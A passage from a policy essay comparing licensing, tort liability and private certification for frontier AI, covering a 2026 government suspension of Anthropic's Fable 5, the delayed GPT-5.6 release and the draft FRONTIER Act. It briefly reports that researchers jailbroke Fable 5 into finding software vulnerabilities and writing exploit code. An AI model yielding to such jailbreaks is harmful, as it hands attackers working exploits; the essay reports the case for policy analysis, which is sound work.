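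Critics object that licences protect the companies that already have them. Axios predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to preserve its own dominance. A $15 million review is 1.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 30% of a $50 million one. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller firms. Khan similarly objects that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan would impose costs on a start-up just as it reached the frontier. Subsidies and a phase-in period would both reduce that burden.

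But the exemption for small companies would let a start-up that built a dangerous model cheaply avoid review, which was roughly Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. It would be better to require a review for any company with a clearly dangerous model, and have the government pay for those that can't afford it.

Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a sixth each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after. A model with the same capability would then fall below the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold within a year and below Anthropic's within two. Under the bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Anthropic would have an agency review the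 criteria it proposes at least once a year, and might eventually add a threshold based on capabilities.

An annual review is the better answer, but ordinary rulemaking could take up most of the year. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, usually 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for review of the final version. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this process. Khan, by contrast, values public consultation because it makes it harder for the best-informed companies to shape the rules in private. Congress could reasonably let the agency change the thresholds quickly and keep the full process for changes to the safety standard.

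Open-weight models are the hardest case for licensing because an agency can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Testers would therefore have to judge what the model could do without them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill at least treats an open release as a deployment. An agency with the power to block releases could stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights but let it offer the model through a monitored service. EFF would object that this deprives the public of the best tools without making anyone safer. That objection is fair for most models but much less convincing for one that gives expert help with a pathogen.

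An American licence would also not stop a foreign company from publishing weights abroad. If anyone could download an equally capable foreign model, refusing a licence to an American one would prevent very little harm. The usual reply is that delay is still valuable while American developers are ahead, because it gives governments time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and disease. Anthropic pairs its rules with spending on such defences, which would help wherever a dangerous model came from. The value of the delay depends on how long the lead lasts and how well governments use the time.

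## Can a government agency judge frontier models well enough and fast enough?

A licence protects the public only if the agency that issues it can tell a dangerous model from a safe one in time. Critics who doubt that agencies can do this often cite the "pacing problem", the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The best-known statement of the idea is by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He argued that the gap arises because laws tend to assume that technology will stay as it was when legislators wrote them, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower to adapt. Since his list includes courts, the pacing problem affects liability as well as licensing.

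People who oppose an AI agency often treat three claims as one: that agencies lack experts, that they are slow, and that organised interests capture them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agency with excellent staff could still take a year to write a rule, and a fast one could still favour organised interests.

### Experts, money and lobbying

Ball argued in 2025 that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can keep people with the right expertise out of government. In *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), he added that the law often forbids agencies from buying computing power as quickly as good auditors would need it.

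But Ball concedes in a footnote to the 2025 paper that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited able experts who put up with these obstacles to serve the public, so he left hiring off his list of problems unique to government. This is a big concession, because an agency for frontier AI could be small. If it needed 100 specialists at $1 million a year each, their salaries would cost $100 million, or $5 million per review if it did 20 reviews a year. Congress would have to exempt the agency from the normal pay scale, as it already does for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators.

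The American institute became CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in 2025. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, calls CAISI's evaluations rigorous and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test their models before release since 2024. The think tank sees this as a reason to keep the testing voluntary.

Ball doubts that a government agency could keep up with frontier AI. He thinks a regulator would have to use frontier AI itself, and agencies usually adopt new tools late. He also expects Congress to underfund any agency it creates, even one that both parties support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often won bipartisan support, but BIS had too little money to enforce them properly, used outdated computer systems and faced a possible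 budget cut.

Licence fees could solve much of an agency's funding problem. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and the money let it hire more reviewers and decide much faster. Critics worry that the fees make the FDA too eager to please the companies. Even the FDA's current target of about ten months for a standard application would be far too slow for a frontier model, which might be out of date by then.

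Ball worries less about the technology industry capturing an AI regulator than about teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies doing so, because AI threatens their work. He accepts that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, but he says that the technology industry has rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. A single powerful AI agency would give the threatened groups one place to lobby for limits on the technology. They might ask for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work.

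Ball's example of such a rule comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate, so these groups evidently don't need a central agency to pursue their interests. He also accepts that they will lobby over AI under any regulatory system. His argument is strong against a general-purpose AI regulator, but much weaker against an agency that could refuse a licence only because of the risk of biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Such an agency would have little to offer a lawyers' association unless Congress later widened its powers.

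### The June order and the recall of Fable 5

The federal government tested some of these claims in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order also said it did not authorise any mandatory licensing.

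The order left important gaps. The 30 days come before the developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", not before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or specifies when everyone else can have the model. The order cites no statute that would let the government impose a review. Its tests cover only hacking, so the model in the pathogen case might not have qualified. The agencies designing the framework had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but did not have to give CAISI any part in the testing.

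Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order laid the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Ball predicted that the system would be mandatory in practice.

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21pm on June 12 to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

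The government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

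On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

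The Commerce Department did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the order's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

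The letter that ended the controls supports this reading. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, including for any "deemed export", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. So for 18 days, Anthropic did need a federal licence to offer Fable 5 to foreigners, and in practice to anyone. The President had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the requirement began. Because Anthropic complied, the episode did not settle whether export-control law covers online access to a model.

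On the public evidence, the order was probably a mistake, because if much weaker models could do the same things, taking Fable 5 away from everyone prevented very little harm. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known something it did not publish. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government employed people who could judge the model well, but it either acted before they had finished or did not follow their advice.

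### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this to "become the long-term default". On July 8, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

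No public order forced OpenAI to wait. But Anthropic had lost access to its own newest models two weeks earlier and, as Bove notes, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request almost as an order.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration had started to decide which companies could use the latest frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases.

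The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, 60 days after the order, but it has described the contents only in general terms. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, says the framework covers models whose developers keep the code private. If so, it leaves out open-weight models, which no agency can recall after release. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies.

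CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still secret, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but declined to hand over key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

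An agency could reasonably keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published questions. But that reason does not apply to the rules about who decides, how long a review can take or how a company can appeal.

### What does the episode show about licensing?

Critics across the political spectrum call the result licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) describes "a licensing system in disguise", and the liberal Center for American Progress calls it licensing in all but name. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's case-by-case interventions "shadow AI policy".

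The label fits the Fable 5 order very well, because Anthropic needed a licence and did not have one. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI agreed to wait. In both cases the government could delay a model without publishing a standard, meeting a deadline or giving the developer a clear way to appeal.

Ball complained on June 26 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected the administration to refuse every request for a general release until it had some kind of safety standard, but the government allowed the general release of Fable 5 within a week and of GPT-5.6 within two, before finishing the framework. These decisions do support his complaint, since the public still can't tell what changed officials' minds about GPT-5.6.

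Many in the industry disliked the uncertainty too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some now yearned for Biden-style regulation. Ball compares them to the cryptocurrency companies that fought the Biden administration and then decided they would prefer clear rules.

Defenders of licensing reply that the episode shows what happens without a statute and a properly staffed agency. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but that it should do so through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

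This reply is mostly right about the law. A statute could require a published standard, a deadline and a right to appeal, whose absence was the critics' main complaint. The reply is less convincing about staffing, because the government already had a well-regarded testing centre and apparently made poor use of it.

Ball says that senior officials fired a new director of CAISI within days of hiring him, although the director had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ball also repeats reports that the rest of the staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not talk to other agencies. His essay names no source for either claim, and he was about to join OpenAI, whose model the government was then holding back. Anthropic's account shows that CAISI's researchers were working by the end of June, so any stop-work order had ended or had exceptions by then.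 But if Ball is even roughly right, the main obstacle was political leadership rather than an inability to recruit experts, and a licensing statute would not automatically remove it.

The episode gives little support to Ball's theory of capture, since there is no sign that teachers or lawyers influenced these decisions. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* suggests a different danger. The order invites leading developers to help design the framework and choose the trusted partners, so large, well-connected companies could shape the rules for everyone else. The Center for American Progress also worries about political favouritism. It imagines an administration that secretly gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other.

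Some critics suspect that the administration singled out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had already labelled a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this, because it suggests officials were worried about any model with similar abilities. But OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an order that shut down a product already on the market. Without published reasons, retaliation is hard to rule out.

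An agency that often blocks safe models can still be worth having. Suppose it reviews 20 models a year, and one of them has a flaw that adds a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The developer could fix the flaw cheaply if it knew about it. The agency finds the flaw 80% of the time, which prevents an expected $80 million of harm, but it also holds back 10% of the safe models. On average it would hold back 2.7 models a year, about 70% of them safe.

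| Length of each delay | Cost per delayed model | Cost of all delays in a year | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $10 million | $27 million | $80 million |
| 90 days | $50 million | $135 million | $80 million |

The table assumes that each release is worth $100 million to society, spread evenly over six months. Even though most of its refusals are mistakes, the agency does more good than harm if delays last 18 days, but not if they last 90. So an agency that makes frequent mistakes needs a fast way to correct them. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 fairly quickly, after 18 days, but no published rule set a deadline for its decision.

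Another of Ball's arguments against holding models back is that developers learn how to make safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use the models. But Anthropic improved its filter while Fable 5 was unavailable, so developers can fix a known weakness without public users. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests, however, and the company would probably need real users to correct that.

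### How long would the alternatives take?

The government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release. No lawsuit could have stopped it that quickly. Even the *Garcia* case took about two years from the death to a settlement, and larger cases can take far longer. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, a jury awarded punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court reduced the award in 2008. With a similar delay, the final ruling on a frontier model would come long after the model was obsolete.

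That comparison is a little unfair to liability, because the threat of a lawsuit works before anyone sues. But it takes years to find out what courts will treat as reasonable care. Strict liability doesn't depend on that standard, so the delay matters less there, though courts would still need time to settle which harms it covers.

Private auditing would also take years to set up. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and California may not approve any evaluators before then. Ball accepts that passing a federal law and building the profession will take time, but he notes that several private organisations already do related work, including METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models.

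Governments have moved faster on testing than this debate might suggest. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and by August 2024 the American one had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But testing models with the developer's consent is much easier than running a licensing system, which needs a statute, a way to hear appeals and rules that could take most of a year to adopt.

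| | Time to set up | Time to respond to one dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Very little, since courts already hear these cases | The threat works at once, but a judgment can take years |
| Private certification | Probably years, to pass a law and train auditors | Up to a year if audits are annual, or days with continuous monitoring |
| Licensing | Probably years, for a statute, rules and staff | Days or weeks once the agency exists |

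Ball warned in June that if the administration wrote a safety standard the next day, it might be irrelevant by September. If so, a private auditor's standard would become outdated just as fast. Private bodies could revise their standards more quickly because they don't have to follow federal rulemaking procedures. But they would still have to find out what makes a new model dangerous, and nobody has yet found a quick way to do that.

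### Which weaknesses belong to agencies alone?

Ball himself says that any body governing frontier AI will struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. Private auditors, like an agency, depend on developers for information, but they also depend on them for fees. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can judge frontier models well, but not reasons to prefer private certification to an agency.

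Some other weaknesses belong mainly to government: fixed pay scales, slow purchasing rules, annual budgets from Congress and long procedures for changing a rule. Congress could fix most of these through exemptions and licence fees, but it would have to give up some control over spending and give the public less time to object.

Ball adds that developers would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them. Since June, Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers and computing power for their research. But it made these promises just after the government shut down its best product, so they are weak evidence that it trusts the government. A licensing agency could require companies to hand over information, but employees might still speak less openly to officials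 who could close their business.

An agency would also have a monopoly. A developer could switch from an unreasonable certifier to another one, but it would have to leave the country to escape an unreasonable licensing agency. If the agency adopted a bad test, every frontier model would have to pass it. Competing certifiers could try different methods and learn from the results, but developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Competition is therefore better than a monopoly only if unreasonable evaluators are a greater danger than lax ones.

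Political control is probably the hardest weakness to fix. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred the President from firing the head of a consumer-protection agency without good cause. Congress would therefore struggle to stop a President from firing an AI agency's director over an unwelcome finding. It could still require the agency to publish its technical findings, so that a President would have to overrule them publicly.

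Private auditors have more protection, since a President can't fire them directly. But an administration that controlled their licences could threaten to revoke them, so a certification law would need similar safeguards. Courts are the least exposed of the three, because the executive branch can't order a judge to dismiss a victim's lawsuit or award damages based on its opinion of the developer.

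## Do the tools strengthen or weaken one another when combined?

Liability, private certification and licensing fail in different ways, so a combination could work better than any of them alone. In a 1990 article, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, the economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson worked out when combining liability and regulation is better than using either alone. Their model covers negligence liability when companies are unsure how much care a court will demand.

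That uncertainty can lead a company to take too little care or too much. In the pathogen case, the best choice is the $20 million package, which cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. Suppose the developer is sure to win any lawsuit if it buys the package, and has only a 15% chance of losing if it doesn't. Going without the package would cost it $15 million in expected damages, which is less than the $20 million price, so the developer doesn't buy it.

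Now suppose courts are stricter. A developer without the package would certainly lose, one with the package would lose half the time, and one that spent $40 million to bring the risk down to 0.45% would certainly win. The $20 million package would cost the developer $45 million including expected damages, so it spends the $40 million instead. The extra $20 million prevents only $5 million of expected harm.

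A rule that requires the $20 million package corrects the first mistake but not the second, because a safety rule is only a minimum. Kolstad and his co-authors concluded that regulation can usefully correct negligence law when companies would otherwise take too little care, and that the rule should then be less strict than if it were used alone. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in 1984 for a different reason. Some firms are more dangerous than others, and a regulator who can't tell which should set a moderate minimum and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make the most dangerous firms take more care.

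### When following the rule ends the lawsuit

The combination loses much of its value if following the rule protects a company from lawsuits. Suppose the law requires the $20 million package, and the developer's own testers then discover that another $5 million of work would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. The extra work would prevent $30 million of expected harm, but the regulator doesn't know about it. If compliance defeats the families' claims, the developer saves nothing in damages by doing the work. But if compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, the developer has to worry that the testers' report will be used against it in court.

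American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence and let the jury decide. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court ruled for her partly because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning itself. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, the Court held that a federal statute bars most state claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's full review. Michigan passed a law in 1995 that protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs from most lawsuits, but repealed it in 2023.

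A stronger defense is reasonable when the regulator has reviewed the product thoroughly and has good data on it. Juries see the patient whom a product harmed but not the many people it helped, so lawsuits on top of good regulation can drive useful products off the market. A stronger defense fits frontier AI poorly at the moment, because developers learn about new dangers first and any written standard may soon be out of date. California's SB 813 ended up close to the usual American rule.

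### Does certification depend on bad tort law?

A further problem is that a safe harbor is valuable to developers only while they fear lawsuits. In the earlier example, a developer paid $25 million for certification to avoid $30 million a year in misuse claims. Suppose legislators improved tort law so that careful developers rarely lost, and this developer's expected claims fell to $10 million. The reform would be good, but the developer would then leave the certification scheme.

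This is the core of Leicht's objection, which he set out more fully in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, July 2025). Anyone who wants certification to succeed has a reason to keep tort law burdensome for developers. Leicht adds that certifiers would compete with one another but face little outside pressure. In the example, they could all charge almost $30 million before the developer preferred to risk going to court.

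Leicht also fears that the government's own expertise would decline under private certification. Officials can't tell which models need emergency intervention without examining ordinary commercial ones, so they would have to duplicate much of the certifiers' work, and legislators would have little reason to pay for that. An agency that did the routine work itself would build the skills it needed for an emergency. Leicht would therefore accept private certification only if the government also seriously expanded its own capacity.

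The best reply for those who share Ball's view of tort law is that certification can offer rewards other than immunity. If a developer makes $100 million a year from government contracts, and the government buys only from certified companies, a certificate that costs $25 million is worth getting even if nobody ever sues. Insurance is a weaker reward, because a company that doesn't fear lawsuits has little to insure. But it can still work if liability is more predictable, and insurers would probably prefer that. Customers might also demand certificates, though they would care mainly about risks to themselves.

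A good reform of tort law would make careless developers pay and leave careful ones alone. The public would then have less need of certificates for ordinary harms, so it arguably wouldn't matter much if certification shrank. Certification would still be needed for catastrophes, because even a perfectly accurate court can't collect $1 trillion from a $50 billion company. Contracts, insurance and customers would also fail to restrain a developer that expected its next model to transform the world. For catastrophic risk, the only convincing answer to Leicht is to make certification compulsory, which is why Ball's openness to this in 2026 matters so much. Legislators could then improve tort law without causing developers to leave the scheme.

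In the Washington Examiner, Gillian Hadfield partly answers the question of the government's expertise. She argues that funding CAISI to run the tests is not enough because good tests don't exist yet, and that licensing private verifiers would draw money and talent into inventing them. A certification law can also fund public expertise directly. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and could give CAISI much less.

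### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would make verification compulsory for companies that earn over $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each would have to retain a CAISI-licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether the company followed its published safety framework and whether that framework was adequate.

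The draft defines protection as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this is a low standard. In the pathogen case, the release is worth $100 million to the developer and everyone else together. A weak $5 million package that left a 0.9% risk would mean $90 million of expected harm, so the model would pass. Society would gain an expected $5 million from that release, compared with $30 million if the developer bought the $20 million package.

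By the logic of the 1990 article, a low minimum standard is acceptable as long as lawsuits push developers to exceed it. The draft keeps that pressure because it contains no liability shield for developers and, according to its sponsors' summary, would leave common law remedies such as negligence suits in place.

It treats the verifiers very differently. If a model contributed to a catastrophe, people could sue its IVO only over deaths or serious injuries that the IVO had caused through wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim, even against an IVO that had deliberately lied. This gives up little deterrence in practice, since few verifiers could pay such a sum, but it means that deterring misconduct by verifiers depends almost entirely on CAISI's willingness to revoke their licences.

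The government's power to stop a dangerous model is limited because it would need a court order. If a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the independent verification organization (IVO) would have to tell the US Attorney General within seven days, along with any state attorneys general who had opted in. The attorneys general could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court for an injunction. Fathom describes this as accountability without a unilateral government veto, and Hadfield says a court could block deployment.

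But an injunction would only enforce the duties in the statute, which would require a developer to hire an IVO, give it access, report how the developer responded to the findings and follow the developer's own framework. The draft doesn't clearly require the developer to make the changes the IVO recommends. If a developer followed a weak framework and declined to improve it, a court might have nothing to enforce. The Commerce Department could probably fix this, because the draft lets it write rules on how developers must manage catastrophic risk.

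The draft would also preempt some state laws by barring states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 most. It thinks chatbot laws would be harder to classify, since a rule about how a company offers a chatbot might also force it to change how it trains the model. The federal rules on transparency and verification would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

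### The FRONTIER Act and Fathom's two tiers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the frontier AI provisions on July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require far fewer companies to use a licensed IVO than the earlier one. Some smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, and the auditor would not need a federal licence.

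| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| When verification starts | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence for an IVO able to take on the work |
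| Who can stop a dangerous model | A court, if an attorney general sues over a violation | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order, or a court as in the draft |
| Lawsuits against developers | No shield | No shield |
| State laws | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Displaces new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |

The emergency order is the largest change, and it brings the bill much closer to licensing. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. In the pathogen case, the Secretary could stop the release even if the developer had fully followed its framework.

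A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the Secretary could renew. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence. These orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government apparently used a private export-control letter for that purpose with Fable 5 in June, and it could no longer do so.

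These limits would be a clear improvement on the June episode, but they leave the Secretary a lot of discretion. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the catastrophe itself apparently doesn't have to be close. On a broad reading, any model with a material chance of causing a disaster would qualify. Courts also couldn't review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. An 18-day suspension like Fable 5's could therefore end before a judge had looked at it, though the Secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days.

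The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the July version to the draft but was not satisfied with it either (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

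Both texts resemble one of the two tiers of verification that Fathom wants. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. For other harms to people and property, it would keep verification voluntary and reward it with a market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. Fathom also thinks competition among verifiers suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one, which is consistent with the evidence that firms shop for lenient auditors.

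The compulsory half of this split is sound, because a developer that must take part doesn't need immunity as a reward. Whether the voluntary half is sound depends on what "legal clarity" means. If it means protection from lawsuits, it would remove liability where liability works best, in cases like *Raine*, with a known victim and a company that can pay. Letting a developer show its verification to the jury would be a smaller reward, but those victims could still sue.

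### Removing one tool before another exists

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would also take effect before its requirements for developers. If the Act became law on January 1, 2027, preemption would begin immediately, but developers would not need a federal safety framework until 2028. If Commerce licensed the first suitable IVO in January 2028, the largest developers might not need one until January 2029.

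Whether this leaves a gap depends on what "new" means in the bill. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas it covers. If "new" means only duties that states create after the bill passes, SB 53 and the Illinois audits would continue. If it also includes duties in existing AI laws, California could no longer require safety frameworks during the year before the federal requirement began, and Illinois might never hold its first audit. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty took effect.

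The bill would leave a more lasting gap for smaller models. The preemption clause covers all AI developers, but the federal duties apply only to those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If a start-up built a dangerous model with half that much computing, federal law wouldn't require a safety framework or audit, and a state couldn't require either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. A state couldn't pass its own licensing law either, because the bill defines auditing and verification to include any approval required before release.

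Tort law would still apply, because the bill exempts general laws that don't target AI developers. Liability is not one of the three areas, so a state could probably also make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would. Such a statute would have been at greater risk under the June draft, since a court might have seen it as a law about developing AI models. The FRONTIER Act is better in this respect, but liability alone would do little to prevent a small developer with few assets from causing a catastrophe.

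Other federal efforts have offered less in return for limiting the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and federal agencies to use their funding to pressure states that kept such laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) said the order itself doesn't preempt any state law but might discourage states from enforcing theirs, though Illinois still enacted SB 315 seven months after the order.

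In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that went further. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. It also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. If courts read "penalising" to include damages, the families in the pathogen case would lose their claim against the developer, and no new regulator would exist to prevent the attack.

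A state can make the same mistake with a liability shield. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). According to the synopsis of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms are death or serious injury to at least 100 people, at least $1 billion of property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction (Tech Newsday, 2026, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*).

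SB 3444 is almost the reverse of Ball's softer proposal, which would restore liability for the largest incidents. In the pathogen case, buying the $20 million package currently saves the developer up to $50 million in expected damages, if the families can prove their claims. Under SB 3444, buying it would save a merely careless developer nothing. Deterrence would weaken most for disasters large enough to qualify for the bill's protection but small enough that the company could have paid the damages.

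The public would have received very little in exchange for this immunity, since the synopsis mentions no outside check on the developer's safeguards. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, which might have involved more scrutiny, but neither route was compulsory. According to BillTrack50, the Act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so developers would have lost their immunity when those federal rules arrived.

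Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers publish safety plans and held them liable for serious harm to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. On May 22 the state Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). About six weeks later, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits.

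## Which camp prefers which tool, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the dangers of frontier AI in similar terms, yet in spring 2026 they backed opposing bills in Illinois. People's beliefs about three things might explain which tool they prefer: how competent government agencies are, how fast AI will improve, and how likely a catastrophe is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dean Ball for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, said the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find a loss of control over AI. That belief predicts fairly well how much people want the government to do, but it is a poor predictor of which tool they choose.

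### Conservatives who expect transformative AI

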